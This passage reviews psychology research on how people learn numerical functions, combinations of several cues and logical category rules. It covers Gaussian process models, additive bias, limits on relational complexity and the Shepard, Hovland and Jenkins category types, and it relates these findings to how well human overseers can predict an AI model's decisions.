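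With the kernel K(x, x′) = 1 + xx′, this can amount to a rule. Using the last two training points from the example and no random error, the formula gives the remembered outputs weights of −2 and 3, so the prediction for 9 is −2 × 36 + 3 × 49 = 75. This is the straight-line answer, although the calculation never fits a line. Adding the term x²x′² to the kernel and using the last three points gives 3 × 25 − 8 × 36 + 6 × 49 = 81, as a quadratic rule would. A radial basis kernel with θ₂ = 1 and the last two points gives only 0.8, because 9 is hardly similar to 6 or 7 under that kernel and the prediction falls back toward its default of zero.

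Fitting a rule made of fixed building blocks, with normally distributed expectations about the numbers b, always gives the same predictions as a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel. The reverse also holds, though the rule may need infinitely many building blocks. So within this family of models, people's predictions alone cannot show whether they use rules or similarity.

Lucas and colleagues combined four kernels, one each for rising lines, falling lines, quadratics and other smooth curves (the radial basis kernel), with prior weights in the ratio 8 : 1 : 0.1 : 0.01, or about 88%, 11%, 1% and 0.1%. A rising line therefore starts out 80 times as probable as a quadratic, and the learner will prefer the quadratic only once the examples are more than 80 times as probable under the quadratic as under the line. A few noisy examples may not meet that threshold, but a long series of precise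 ones easily will.

### How well the models match people

The 8:1 ratio comes from how often rising and falling lines appeared in the chains of learners. Lucas and colleagues had no such counts for the other two weights, so they chose values that matched the known order of difficulty. Reproducing that order is therefore weaker evidence for the model than if those weights had come from an independent source.

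The table shows correlations between each model and people. The first three columns cover errors on the 13 training curves from the previous section, and the last covers extrapolation of DeLosh's quadratic. The two hybrid models, from McDaniel and Busemeyer, learn to associate inputs with a stock of ready-made curves.

| Model | Errors, all curves | Rank order of errors | Errors, average within experiments | Quadratic extrapolation |
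|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALM | .83 | .55 | .99 | – |
| EXAM | learns as ALM does | learns as ALM does | learns as ALM does | .96 |
| Polynomial hybrid | .45 | .51 | .97 | – |
| Logistic hybrid | .93 | .77 | .90 | – |
| Gaussian process, radial basis kernel only | .93 | .80 | .96 | .92 |
| Gaussian process, all four kernels | .89 | .74 | .96 | .51 |
| Gaussian process, several relationships allowed | .93 | .79 | .97 | .96 |

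Lucas and colleagues write that nearly all their models match the human errors more closely than any older model. Their own figures don't support this, since the logistic hybrid beats the four-kernel model on the first two measures and ALM has the highest score on the third. More surprisingly, the radial basis kernel does very well on its own, even though it has no special preference for straight lines. So the order of difficulty is poor evidence that people have such a preference, and extrapolation and the chains of learners are much better evidence.

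Correlations also ignore any constant error and any stretching of the scale, so EXAM's correlation of .999 with people on the straight line doesn't show whether it reproduces their low guesses. EXAM also had an advantage because DeLosh and colleagues tuned two settings separately for each curve, while each Gaussian process model kept one set of values for all the curves.

The four-kernel model's poor score on the quadratic shows how much the prior weights can matter. An earlier version, in *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes* (Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues, 2009), gave quadratics a weight of 9% instead of 1%. Its correlation with the same human answers was .88, although other details of the model also differed.

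The model in the last row of the table can assign each example to one of several relationships, which lets it reproduce the two-way answers that EXAM cannot. An example joins an existing relationship with probability proportional to the number of examples already in it, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a number α. With α = 1 and nine examples in a single relationship, the tenth has a 10% chance of starting another. Lucas and colleagues used two settings to fit all the results: α = 1 for the data in the table, and α = 10 for the jumps and the chains, which raises that 10% to 53%.

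### Is a straight line a sensible thing to expect?

Strong expectations help a learner who has few examples. Griffiths shows why in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases* by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts: random noise, the square of the bias (how far the learner's average prediction is from the truth) and the variance (how much the prediction changes from one set of examples to another).

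Griffiths drew 100 sets of ten noisy points from a quadratic and fitted three kinds of curve to each set. Straight lines had high bias but fairly low variance. Eighth-degree polynomials had low bias, but their predictions varied widely between sets. Quadratics did well on both bias and variance. With 100 points per set, the eighth-degree polynomials became nearly as stable as the quadratics. So a person who sees only a few examples is better off expecting a simple rule, provided the true rule is about that simple.

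It is hard to measure whether straight lines are common enough to justify people's expectation of them. Lucas and colleagues point out that many everyday physical relationships are roughly linear, and that objects of similar shape get wider in proportion to their height. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) used a language model to generate realistic learning problems. About 75% of the resulting functions were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. This order resembles the order of difficulty for people.

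That agreement could also arise because language models learn from what people write, and people may describe the world as more linear than it is. Lucas and colleagues raised the same problem in 2015, arguing that any census of functions would reflect the biases of whoever conducted it.

### Expectations other than straight lines

Most of these models start with a few curves that the researchers chose. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) instead inferred the kernel from people's answers. They showed online participants part of a curve, asked them to continue it, and searched for the kernel that made all the continuations most probable. In simulations, a single continuation was too little to recover a known kernel, but several were enough. The method assumes that different people share one set of expectations, which Wilson and colleagues admit is not entirely correct.

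Straight lines are a default that people abandon when they can see a different pattern. In one experiment, 20 people continued five irregular curves that all came from the same kernel, and then saw the first curve again. Their second attempts were more confident and closer to that kernel, though they still expected distant points to be more closely related than they were. In another experiment, 40 people continued a sawtooth and a series of steps. Some continued the sawtooth convincingly, while standard Gaussian process models soon drifted back to an average value.

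Wilson and colleagues also measured people's preference for simplicity. They showed people five points and seven curves that passed through them, and collected 200 rankings of the curves. The curve favoured by a standard statistical criterion was ranked first in 37% of them. The curve that had generated the points was ranked first in between 15% and 18%, as was each of two smoother curves. The three wigglier curves were rarely ranked first. An overseer with these preferences will tend to pick too simple an account of a model when several fit.

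To explain how people recognise patterns like the sawtooth, *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people build complicated functions from three simple parts: a line, a repeating wave and a smooth curve. Each part has its own kernel. Adding the kernels for a line and a wave gives a seasonal pattern on a steady trend, like ice cream sales in a growing town. Multiplying them gives a wave whose swings change in size.

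*Précis for “Towards a unifying theory of generalization”* (Schulz, 2018) summarises the experiments. People chose continuations built from these parts more often than the alternatives, even for curves that came from a different kind of kernel. Schulz then compared 15 curves built from the parts with 15 that were not, after matching the two sets on many statistical measures. People rated the first 15 as more predictable, learned them more easily from examples, remembered them better and noticed changes to them more readily. This is good evidence that a curve's structure affects learning beyond the effect of how wiggly it is. It also helps explain why people find a cyclic curve hard to learn one point at a time but easy to continue when they can see the repetition in a picture.

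### Forecasting performance on a new rule

For a rule with one numerical input, the theories make usable forecasts. If a model's interest rates curve upwards as loans get larger, EXAM predicts how much reviewers will underestimate the rate on each large loan. Someone planning a test of overseers could calculate these errors beforehand and focus the test on the inputs where they are largest. None of these studies used the outputs of a trained AI model, so nobody has checked how accurate such forecasts would be.

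Theory can also estimate how many examples it takes to learn a curve. Schulz reports that, for certain kernels, the expected error after n examples is proportional to (σ²/n)^((2p−1)/2p), where σ² is the noise and p measures smoothness. Halving the error takes four times as many examples at p = 1, but only about 2.3 times as many at p = 3. When people rated how predictable a curve was, their ratings followed this pattern and depended more on smoothness than on noise or the number of examples.

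Forecasts about individuals are less certain. In *Exploring the Representation of Linear Functions*, León-Villagrá, Klar and colleagues (2019) trained people on 25 similar straight lines and then had them choose 240 times between two candidate lines. The choices clustered around several combinations of slope and starting height, with the largest clusters usually close to the lines from training. However, they had to exclude 262 of their 454 participants, most of them because their choices never stabilized.

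The order of the examples also affects how easily people learn. Busemeyer and colleagues report that quadratic and cyclic curves are easier to learn when the inputs arrive in increasing order than in random order. The Gaussian process models assume perfect memory and give the same prediction for any order.

A larger gap is explaining how the meaning of the quantities affects learning. Busemeyer and colleagues report that people learn better when the labels suggest the right relationship and worse when they suggest the wrong one, as when higher prices go with lower quality. Byun found that none of the major theories of the time explained why people return to such prior knowledge when they extrapolate. A Gaussian process could represent this knowledge by changing the prior weights, but someone would first have to measure what loan reviewers expect about income and interest. *A Self-Supervised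 Framework for Function Learning and Extrapolation* (2021) points out that the basic Gaussian process approach depends on the researcher's choice of kernels.

The same equations apply when there are several inputs, but the prior weights come from experiments with only one input. Schulz tested a game in which three changing elements determined how many emeralds each of four planets would yield. A Gaussian process with a radial basis kernel predicted people's choices better than the other models, and was most accurate in the simplest version, where each element had only two values. That kernel treats situations as similar when all their elements are similar, so its success doesn't show whether people had worked out how the elements combine. The formula is even harder to apply to written inputs such as loan applications, because it requires a number for how similar any two applications seem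 to the reviewer, and experiments with bars, dots and curves don't provide one.

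## How many inputs can people combine, and can they learn interactions?

Most of the outputs that an overseer has to predict depend on several facts at once, as a loan decision does. Psychologists study how people learn rules with several inputs, called cues, in multiple-cue learning experiments, which otherwise work like the function-learning experiments. A teacher who predicts final grades from four test results, and later sees the real grades, learns in much the same way.

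*Representational Shifts in a Multiple-Cue Judgment Task with Continuous Cues* (Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson, 2004) lists the main findings of the older research. A weighted sum of the cues describes people's judgments well. People use only a few of the cues, and different people give them very different weights. They also weight the cues inconsistently from case to case, and find it hard to explain how they use them. According to one explanation in *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, people are inconsistent because they have rule-like beliefs about each cue (for example, that fever suggests pneumonia) but combine them informally instead of using a formula.

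The tendency to add up the separate effects of several inputs is an additive bias. It differs from the linear bias found with single inputs, because a person could add up curved effects. In *Information integration in multiple-cue judgments*, Slovic and Brehmer tested whether the strain of combining several cues makes people treat curved effects as straight. Their three experiments did not support this.

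The good fit of a weighted sum is weak evidence that people add, because a weighted sum also approximates many non-additive rules. Tasks in which adding gives the wrong answers provide better evidence.

### Adding and multiplying

Juslin, Karlsson and Olsson published two such experiments in 2008, which Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson (2008), in *Exemplar-based inference in multi-attribute decision making*, review alongside related work. Students at Umeå University in Sweden estimated the toxicity of a fictitious "Death Bug" with four features, such as long or short legs. Each feature C counts as 0 or 1. For some students, the features added up:

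toxicity = 50 + 4C₁ + 3C₂ + 2C₃ + C₄

For others, each feature multiplied the effect of the rest:

toxicity = 51 + 0.0009875 × e^(4C₁ + 3C₂ + 2C₃ + C₄)

In the additive task, the first feature always adds 4 points. In the multiplicative task, it adds 0.05 points when the other three features are absent and 21.35 points when they are all present. Eleven of that task's 16 possible bugs have toxicities between 51.0 and 51.4, and a few are far more toxic.

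The students saw 11 of the bugs 20 times each and were told the correct toxicity after every guess. They then judged all 16 without feedback. The five new bugs included the one with none of the features and the one with all four.

These new bugs distinguish between two ways of doing the task. People who have learned what each feature contributes should judge new bugs as accurately as old ones, and should give the two extreme bugs more extreme values than any in training. If people instead rely on exemplar memory, they average the toxicities of remembered bugs, giving more weight to similar ones, so their judgments can't fall outside the range of the toxicities they remember.

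In the usual exemplar model, a remembered bug loses a fixed share of its weight for each feature on which it differs from the new bug. If each difference cuts the weight to a tenth, the model predicts a toxicity of about 54.3 for the bug with all four features in the multiplicative task. The true toxicity is 72.75, and the most poisonous bug in training had a toxicity of 59.

The students judged the old bugs about equally well in both tasks, but judged the new ones much worse in the multiplicative task. Juslin and colleagues also fitted an additive model and an exemplar model to the last part of training, and used them to predict the later judgments. In the additive task, the additive model accounted for 95% of the variance in the judgments and the exemplar model for 89%. In the multiplicative task, the additive model accounted for 46% and the exemplar model for 92%. The two models' results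 in the additive task are too close to show much by themselves, so the evidence that people add comes largely from how the students judged the new bugs.

Juslin and colleagues explain the shift by assuming that people can consciously compare only two cases at a time. If two bugs differ only in their legs and their toxicities differ by 4 points, a person can conclude that the legs are worth 4 points. In the multiplicative task, the answer changes from one comparison to the next, so people rely on memory instead.

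The second experiment tested this explanation by changing the order of the bugs. For some students, only one feature changed from each trial to the next, while for others several changed. Changing one feature at a time improved early learning in the additive task but worsened it in the multiplicative one. Changing one input and watching the output is a natural way for an overseer to investigate a model. This suits a model that adds the effects of its inputs, but it may slow down learning when the inputs interact strongly.

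The 2004 experiment found a similar pattern with finer-grained inputs. Its 32 participants estimated how much of a medical substance various herbs contained, using four features with 11 possible values each. After 300 training trials, the average error was 14.45 mg in the additive task and 23.56 mg in the multiplicative one. Part of that gap may reflect the wider range of correct answers in the multiplicative task (509 to 650 mg, versus 500 to 600 mg in the additive task). More tellingly, judgments in the multiplicative task did not go beyond the range participants had seen in training.

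An additive rule best described 14 of the 17 people in the additive task, and exemplar memory best described 10 of the 15 in the multiplicative task. A multiplicative rule best described the other five, but Karlsson and colleagues doubt that they had learned to multiply, because the two models make similar predictions and the data were noisy. Errors in both tasks were larger when two of the four features lowered the output, which fits the finding that people learn falling lines more slowly than rising ones.

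### When people fail to switch to memory

Exemplar memory at least lets people answer correctly on familiar cases, but they do not always use it when they should. In 2006, Olsson, Enkvist and Juslin transformed the additive toxicity score so that the new toxicity rose to a peak of 60 at a score of 55 and then fell. As a result, two bugs with no features in common could be equally poisonous, and two bugs that differed in only one feature could be 6 points apart.

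After 220 trials, students judged even the 11 familiar bugs extremely poorly. Doubling the training to 440 trials brought no significant improvement. Another group did better after the experimenters told them that working out a rule was impossible and that they should memorise the bugs. Karlsson and colleagues conclude that memorising is a strategy people have to choose, and that they return to looking for a rule if memorising doesn't help early on. An overseer who is convinced that a model follows a simple rule might therefore fail to learn even the cases they have seen repeatedly.

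The kind of feedback also affects which strategy people use. In an earlier version of the additive task, some students learned each bug's exact toxicity and others learned only whether it was dangerous. As the additive model predicts, 50% of students with exact feedback showed no systematic difference between their judgments of new and old bugs, compared with 28% of those with yes-or-no feedback. A loan reviewer who sees only approvals and rejections also gets yes-or-no feedback, and may rely on remembered applications even if the model adds up points.

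Later studies support the idea that people use exemplar memory in multiplicative tasks, but they make the division between strategies less clear. Stillesjö, Nyberg and Karlsson Wirebring (2019), in *Building Memory Representations for Exemplar-Based Judgment*, trained 27 people on another multiplicative bug task, and an exemplar model described 26 of them better than an additive model did. Karlsson Wirebring, Stillesjö and colleagues (2018), in *A Similarity-Based Process for Human Judgment in the Parietal Cortex*, scanned people while they made both kinds of judgment and found that one brain region was active in both. Activity in that region predicted how well the exemplar model fitted. This suggests that people compare cases with remembered ones even while they apply a rule.

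Izydorczyk and Bröder (2021), in *Exemplar-based judgment or direct recall*, object that people may recall the answer for a familiar case without comparing it with others. The usual way of fitting exemplar models does not separate these two processes. The objection weakens the evidence about how people judge bugs they have already seen, but it does not explain their poor judgments of new ones.

### What an additive learner misses

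An additive rule with n yes-or-no inputs has n + 1 numbers to learn, one for each input and one for the starting value. A rule that allows every possible interaction has 2ⁿ, one for each combination of inputs. For the six facts in a loan application, that is 7 numbers versus 64, and for 20 facts it is 21 versus more than a million. So a person who assumes that a rule is additive can learn it from far fewer examples, and the question is how much accuracy they lose when the assumption is wrong.

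Suppose the output is 1 when two inputs are both on, and 0 otherwise. The inputs are independent, and each is on half the time. If s equals 1 for an input that is on and −1 for one that is off, then

output = (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂)/4 = ¼ + ¼s₁ + ¼s₂ + ¼s₁s₂

The last three terms are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so each accounts for a third of the variance in the output. Two of them depend on only one input each, so the best additive rule captures 2/3 of the variance and misses only the interaction, s₁s₂.

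The same method works for the rule "all k inputs are on". Multiplying out the brackets gives 2ᵏ terms of equal size, of which one is constant and k involve a single input. The additive share of the variance is then

k / (2ᵏ − 1)

This is 3/7 for three inputs, 4/15 for four, and 5/31 (about 16%) for five. In the multiplicative bug task, a similar calculation gives about 44% across the 16 bugs.

For the rule "exactly one of the two inputs is on", the additive share is zero, because the output is ½ − ½s₁s₂. Someone who tracks each input separately will find that neither affects the output, although the two together determine it.

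Variance can be a misleading guide when the output is a yes-or-no decision. For "both inputs are on", the best additive rule gives ¾ when both are on, ¼ when one is on and −¼ when neither is. A reviewer who says "yes" to anything above ½ will always be right. For "all five inputs are on", the best additive rule gives only 6/32 even when all five are on, so the same reviewer will always say "no". This is right in 31 of 32 cases but misses the only one where the answer is "yes". Lowering the cutoff to 5/32 would fix this, but a reviewer with 97% accuracy has little reason to suspect a problem.

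### How many variables people can consider together

Even a person who looks for interactions can consider only a limited number of inputs at once. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, argue that the number of variables people must relate limits them more than the amount of information does. They define a task's relational complexity as the number of interacting variables a person must consider at once in its hardest step, using the least demanding strategy available.

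Halford and colleagues propose that people can process about one four-variable relation at a time. In their example, a person's choice of restaurant depends on how much money they have, which is a relation between two variables. If the importance of the occasion also matters, but mostly when the person has plenty of money, the relation has three variables. If hunger also interacts with these, it has four.

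An additive rule is much less demanding. A reviewer who adds up points has to keep track of only the running total and the next item, so a rule with ten inputs takes longer to apply than one with three, but no step is harder.

*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) tested the limit by asking 30 academics who were used to such data to interpret interactions in bar graphs. For each problem, participants had to complete a partial description so that it matched the graph.

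In terms of loans, a two-way interaction might be that a guarantor raises the approval rate more for people without a steady job than for people with one. In a three-way interaction, that difference is larger for large loans than for small ones. In a four-way interaction, the effect of loan size on that difference also depends on whether the applicant has paid late before.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too. *How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) quotes someone working on a four-way problem: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task without taking everything into account, and so make the wrong decision.

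The 1998 limit of four variables includes the output. In the restaurant example, the choice is one of the four, which leaves three inputs. The 2005 study counts only inputs and also puts the limit at four, so "three or four inputs" is a better summary than "exactly four."

People regularly deal with more than four variables by merging several into one, as when a reviewer thinks of debt and income as a single debt ratio, or by splitting the problem into steps. Halford and colleagues acknowledge both strategies but note that merging hides the relations among the merged variables. A reviewer who thinks only in debt ratios cannot tell what a model does when debt and income both double. The 2005 study limited splitting by using interactions in which all the variables have to be considered together.

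That reply defends the experiment, but it also means the limit applies to fewer oversight tasks. The limit applies when a person has no step-by-step procedure and must see the pattern as a whole. "Reject anyone who fails all five of these checks" is a five-way interaction, yet a reviewer with the rule on a card can go through the checks one by one. The experiment also had people read complete graphs, and finding an interaction in scattered examples is probably harder.

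Relating more variables to each other seems to add difficulty of its own, so the result may not be due simply to higher-order interactions having more bars to read. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* provides some evidence for this. Of its 86 participants, 63 answered both items correctly when each problem contained two separate three-variable relations, but only 50 did when it contained one four-variable relation.

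### What helps people learn interactions

People find interactions more easily when they have a reason to look for a particular one. In experiments reported in *The Robustness of the Take The Best Configural Heuristic* (Hoffrage, Garcia-Retamero and Czienskowski, 2005), participants were told which of three substances, A, B and C, each of two patients had taken, and predicted which patient would have the higher temperature. A and B were useless separately but gave a perfect prediction when combined, while C gave the correct prediction 75% of the time.

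Some participants read that the substances acted through the same mechanism at the same time. Others read that they acted through different mechanisms at different times, or were given no causal story. The table shows the percentage of people in each group whose choices best fitted a strategy that merges A and B into one cue.

| What predicted a higher temperature | Same mechanism | Different mechanisms | No story |
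|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of A and B | 50% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Both A and B | 66.7% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither A, B nor their combination | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that the story did not lead people to use a combination with no predictive value. All the percentages are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests small groups, but the difference between stories is large.

Without a story about how the inputs interact, people have too many combinations to check. Eight inputs form 28 pairs, and there are several ways to combine each pair. In computer simulations, Hoffrage and colleagues compared a strategy that considered every pair with one that considered only a few pairs chosen using causal knowledge. Considering every pair worked better on the cases used for learning but worse on new ones, because some useless pairs had predicted well by chance. So it is often sensible to ignore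 most interactions.

Causal information also helps people learn about single inputs. In an experiment by Garcia-Retamero, Wallin and Dieckmann, people who received it looked at fewer cues, made more accurate decisions and judged each cue's reliability more precisely.

What people know about quantities can change how they combine them. When two jugs of water are mixed, their volumes add but their temperatures average, and few people would add the temperatures. *Combining Versus Analyzing Multiple Causes* (Waldmann, 2007) found in four experiments that people switch between such rules depending on the kind of cause. The additive bias is therefore a default that people can abandon. But to give an overseer a useful explanation of an AI model's inputs, someone must already know which inputs interact, and a plausible but false explanation could send the overseer looking for the wrong interaction.

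How people combine inputs also depends on whether the inputs are numbers or words. *Unpacking cognitive processes in additive and non-additive multiple-cue tasks* (Collsiöö, Juslin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two formats in two experiments. With numbers, people added the inputs in the additive task and relied on memory of earlier examples (exemplar memory) in the non-additive one. With words, they generally relied on exemplar memory in both tasks. Numbers therefore helped in the additive task but sometimes hurt in the non-additive one.

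This benefit is modest because words seem to make people less likely to add up the inputs but don't seem to teach them the interaction. A reviewer who reads "high debt" instead of "debt ratio 0.47" may remember past decisions better but still misjudge an unfamiliar application. The result also doesn't fit well with the earlier bug experiments, in which people shifted strategy even though they saw the features as drawings or written statements.

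Other changes of format do some of the combining for the person. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015), Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues gave medical students diagnostic problems, some involving two or three tests. Stating the information as counts of patients instead of probabilities raised the share of correct answers by an average of 37 percentage points. The counts already combine how common the disease is with how accurate the test is. For example, if 8 women with breast cancer and 95 without it have a positive mammogram, then 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer.

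Changing the scale can also turn an interaction into a sum. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) found that people combine several risks using additive shortcuts, which are surprisingly accurate, but that they consistently get the correct answer only when the problem has an additive form. Adding works well for small risks. Two independent risks of 10% combine to 19%, close to their sum of 20%, but two risks of 60% combine to 84%, while their sum is 120%, which is impossible for a probability. In the multiplicative bug task, subtracting 51 from the toxicity and taking the logarithm would make the rule exactly additive, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. A designer who knows that a model multiplies its inputs could show its outputs on such a scale, though an overseer would then have to convert each prediction back.

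## Which logical rules and sequences of steps can people learn?

Many of the outputs an overseer has to predict are categories, such as "approve" or "reject". A rule for sorting cases into categories can be easy to state even when its inputs interact strongly. For example, "approve if exactly one of these two facts is true" is a short rule, but people can't predict its output by weighing each fact separately.

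### Six ways to sort eight shapes

In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published an experiment that psychologists still use to test theories of category learning. People sorted eight shapes into two categories of four. The shapes had three features with two values each, such as square or triangle, black or white, and small or large. There are 70 ways to choose four shapes out of eight, but only six kinds of rule if we treat rules as the same when they differ only in which features or values they use.

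In *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (1994), Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 students, replacing colour with solid or dotted lines. Each student learned two of the six types from feedback. The table gives an example of each type and the average number of trials students took to learn it.

| Type | Shapes in the first category | Trials |
|---|---|---|
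| I | squares | 44 |
| II | black squares and white triangles | 85 |
| III | small squares and large black shapes | 122 |
| IV | shapes with at least two of the features square, black and small | 127 |
| V | squares, except that the large white square trades places with the large white triangle | 134 |
| VI | shapes with exactly one or all three of the features square, black and small | over 190 |

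These counts include the 32 correct answers in a row that ended the training, so people took about 12 trials to learn Type I before that run began. The differences among Types III, IV and V were not significant. Shepard and colleagues had found the same order of difficulty with only six people.

The students learned Type II faster than Type IV, although Type II should be harder for people who tend to add up separate effects. Type II is an "exactly one of two" rule, while in Type IV the separate effects explain three-quarters of the variance. Shepard and colleagues suggested that people learn to ignore the irrelevant feature. Someone who ignores size in Type II has four combinations to learn instead of eight.

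All eight shapes appeared in training, so people could also succeed by memorising the output for each one. Most people probably learned Type VI this way, and only 4 of 40 students failed to master it within 400 trials. The experiment therefore measures how quickly people learn a rule's outputs, but provides little evidence about whether they could predict cases they had not seen.

### When the order changes

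The advantage of Type II over Type IV is the least stable part of the order. In *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, Crump and colleagues (2013) tested the six types online with 228 people, who learned Type II only slightly faster than Types III to V. Many never mastered anything harder than Type I. Higher pay made little difference. Some participants had thought that the rule kept changing, and results improved when later participants had to answer questions about the instructions before starting. With these questions, everyone mastered Type I, 73% mastered Type II, 56% Type IV and 45% Type VI.

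The features also affect how hard each type is to learn. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, used patterned squares whose features were less obvious than shape or colour. Accuracy during training was 71% for Type II and 72% for Type IV. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, tested 288 people on features that are hard to perceive separately, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour. With these features, Type II became harder than Types III, IV and V.

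How easily people learn a rule also depends on their purpose. Kurtz describes a 2002 experiment by Love in which some people rated how pleasant the shapes were instead of sorting them. These people found Type II as hard to learn as Type VI. So people learn a rule like Type II easily when its features are distinct and they are looking for a rule. A reviewer studying a form with labelled boxes meets both conditions, but someone who reads a model's written answers while doing other work may meet neither.

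### Difficulty as the length of a formula

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that a rule is as hard to learn as its shortest logical formula is long. Let a mean "triangle", b "white" and c "large". A prime means "not", letters side by side mean "and", and a plus sign means "or". Listing the four shapes in Type II gives a formula with 12 letters:

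a′b′c′ + a′b′c + abc′ + abc

The first two terms differ only in size, so they reduce to "black square", or a′b′. The last two reduce to ab in the same way. The result, a′b′ + ab, has four letters, and this count is the rule's Boolean complexity. For the six types, Feldman obtained complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the order of difficulty exactly.

Feldman then tested 41 kinds of rule with three or four features. Students saw drawings of amoebas, with all members of a species in the top half of the screen and all non-members below. After a few seconds, they classified each amoeba from memory. Their accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. They were also more accurate when the smaller group was labeled "examples". Together, the two effects explained about half the variance in accuracy.

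The effect of labelling may explain an old finding that people learn "and" rules more easily than "or" rules. "Approve applicants with a steady job and a guarantor" and "reject applicants who lack a steady job or a guarantor" give the same decisions, but the first describes one of the four possible combinations and the second describes the other three. A reviewer might therefore learn a model's behaviour faster by looking for what the rarer decisions have in common.

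*A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) showed that Feldman's approximate method had missed some shorter formulas, and that the corrected lengths no longer predict the order of the six types. For example, Feldman's formula for Type III, a′(bc)′ + ab′c, has six letters. But the category consists of small squares and large black shapes, which can be written with four letters as a′c′ + b′c. Type II also has four letters, yet students needed 122 trials for Type III and 85 for Type II. So the exact match was partly an accident of the method. The looser trend across the 41 rules may still hold, though some of those lengths could also be wrong.

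In *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* (2009), Vigo later suggested a different measure, based on how often a member of the category stays in the category when one of its features changes. In Type I, changing the colour or size of a square always leaves it in the category, and changing its shape never does. The proportions for shape, colour and size are therefore 0, 1 and 1, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 1.41. The same calculation gives 1 for Type II, 0.87 for Types III and IV, 0.71 for Type V and 0 for Type VI. Higher values predict easier learning, so the measure fits the observed order, except that it separates Type V from Types III and IV more than the data do. It has no adjustable settings, and Vigo reports that it also predicts difficulty well for Feldman's 41 rules.

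Any theory based on formula length also needs a list of the symbols a formula may use. If one symbol means "exactly one of", Type VI can be written with only three letters and should be easier than Type III. People find it much harder, which suggests that they have no such symbol, or at least that they don't chain it easily. To infer which symbols people use, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, taught people more than 100 rules for picking objects out of a set and worked out which symbols would best explain the pattern of learning.

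The answer was a fairly large collection of logical operations, rather than the smallest one that could express every rule. It included statements about whether some or all objects have a property, as in "pick each object that shares its shape with another object in the set", but not statements about all possible properties or groups of objects. A formula's length can therefore mislead an overseer about how hard a rule is for people to learn, because the formula may be long only because its notation lacks an operation that people already have.

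### Rules that people cannot put into words

Some categories are hard to describe in ordinary words. Suppose lines on a screen vary in length and tilt. The rule "long lines belong to category A" is easy to state. But if the boundary between categories is diagonal on a graph of length against tilt, a person has to weigh centimetres against degrees and will struggle to explain how. The psychologists Ashby and Maddox call the first kind of task rule-based and the second information-integration. People learn rule-based tasks much faster, even when the two tasks differ only in the rotation of the boundary.

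Ashby and colleagues explain the difference with two learning systems. One tests rules that a person can state, and the other gradually connects what people see with the responses that got good feedback. Some evidence from people with aphasia, a language disorder, fits this account. They do worse than others on a common rule-based sorting test, but not on tasks that depend on overall similarity. But language can't be the whole explanation, because macaques and capuchin monkeys also learn rule-based tasks faster. Pigeons and rats do equally well on both kinds of task.

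Other psychologists, including Nosofsky, Stanton and Zaki and later Newell, Dunn and Kalish, dispute that such results require two systems. Rule-based tasks often depend on one dimension and information-integration tasks on two, so the second kind could be harder for a single system to learn. The dispute is still open, but it makes little practical difference to an overseer. A reviewer who has learned a diagonal boundary from feedback may predict a model well but be unable to write down anything a colleague could check.

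A diagonal boundary can be easy to state in numbers. In *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* (Menghi, Kacar and Penny, 2021), people saw two pies, each with one to five red slices, and predicted sun or rain. In one version, sun was likely when the red slices added up to six, a full pie. In another, sun was likely when both pies had the same number of red slices. Participants then predicted coin tosses from the same pies, where the outcome depended on either the sum or the difference. There was some evidence that people learned better when the second rule combined the slices in the same way as the first, though their accuracy was not always higher. An overseer who has worked out that one model compares debt with income may find it easier to learn another model that does the same.

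People can know a rule and still rely on remembered examples. *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* describes a 1991 experiment by Allen and Brooks in which people sorted imaginary animals into "builders" and "diggers". They knew that a builder has at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Similarity to the animals they saw in training still influenced how they classified new ones. A reviewer who has the right rule written down may likewise hesitate over an applicant who resembles someone the model rejected.

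### Are categories with a straight boundary easier?

Two categories are linearly separable if a weighted sum of the features and a single cutoff can tell them apart. Of the six types, only I and IV are linearly separable. Any loan model that adds up points and approves everyone above a cutoff also sorts applicants into linearly separable categories, so it would help with oversight if people found such categories easier to learn.

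The six types offer little evidence of this, since Type IV was no easier than III or V. But the types also differ in other ways, including how similar the members of each category are to one another. In 1981 Medin and Schwanenflugel compared a separable pair of categories with a non-separable pair that had the same average similarity within and between categories, and found no reliable difference. This evidence was weak, because each group had only 16 people and only 11 of the 32 mastered the task. People averaged 65% on the non-separable categories, and a rule based on one feature would have scored 66%.

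Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, repeated the comparison with 270 students and more training, and found that the non-separable categories were easier. Students classified 81% of the non-separable shapes correctly during training and 92% in the final test, compared with 75% and 84% for the separable shapes. Although the two kinds of category were matched on average similarity, the non-separable ones contained two pairs of very similar members and the separable ones contained none, which probably explains the difference. Each category also had only three members, which favours memorisation.

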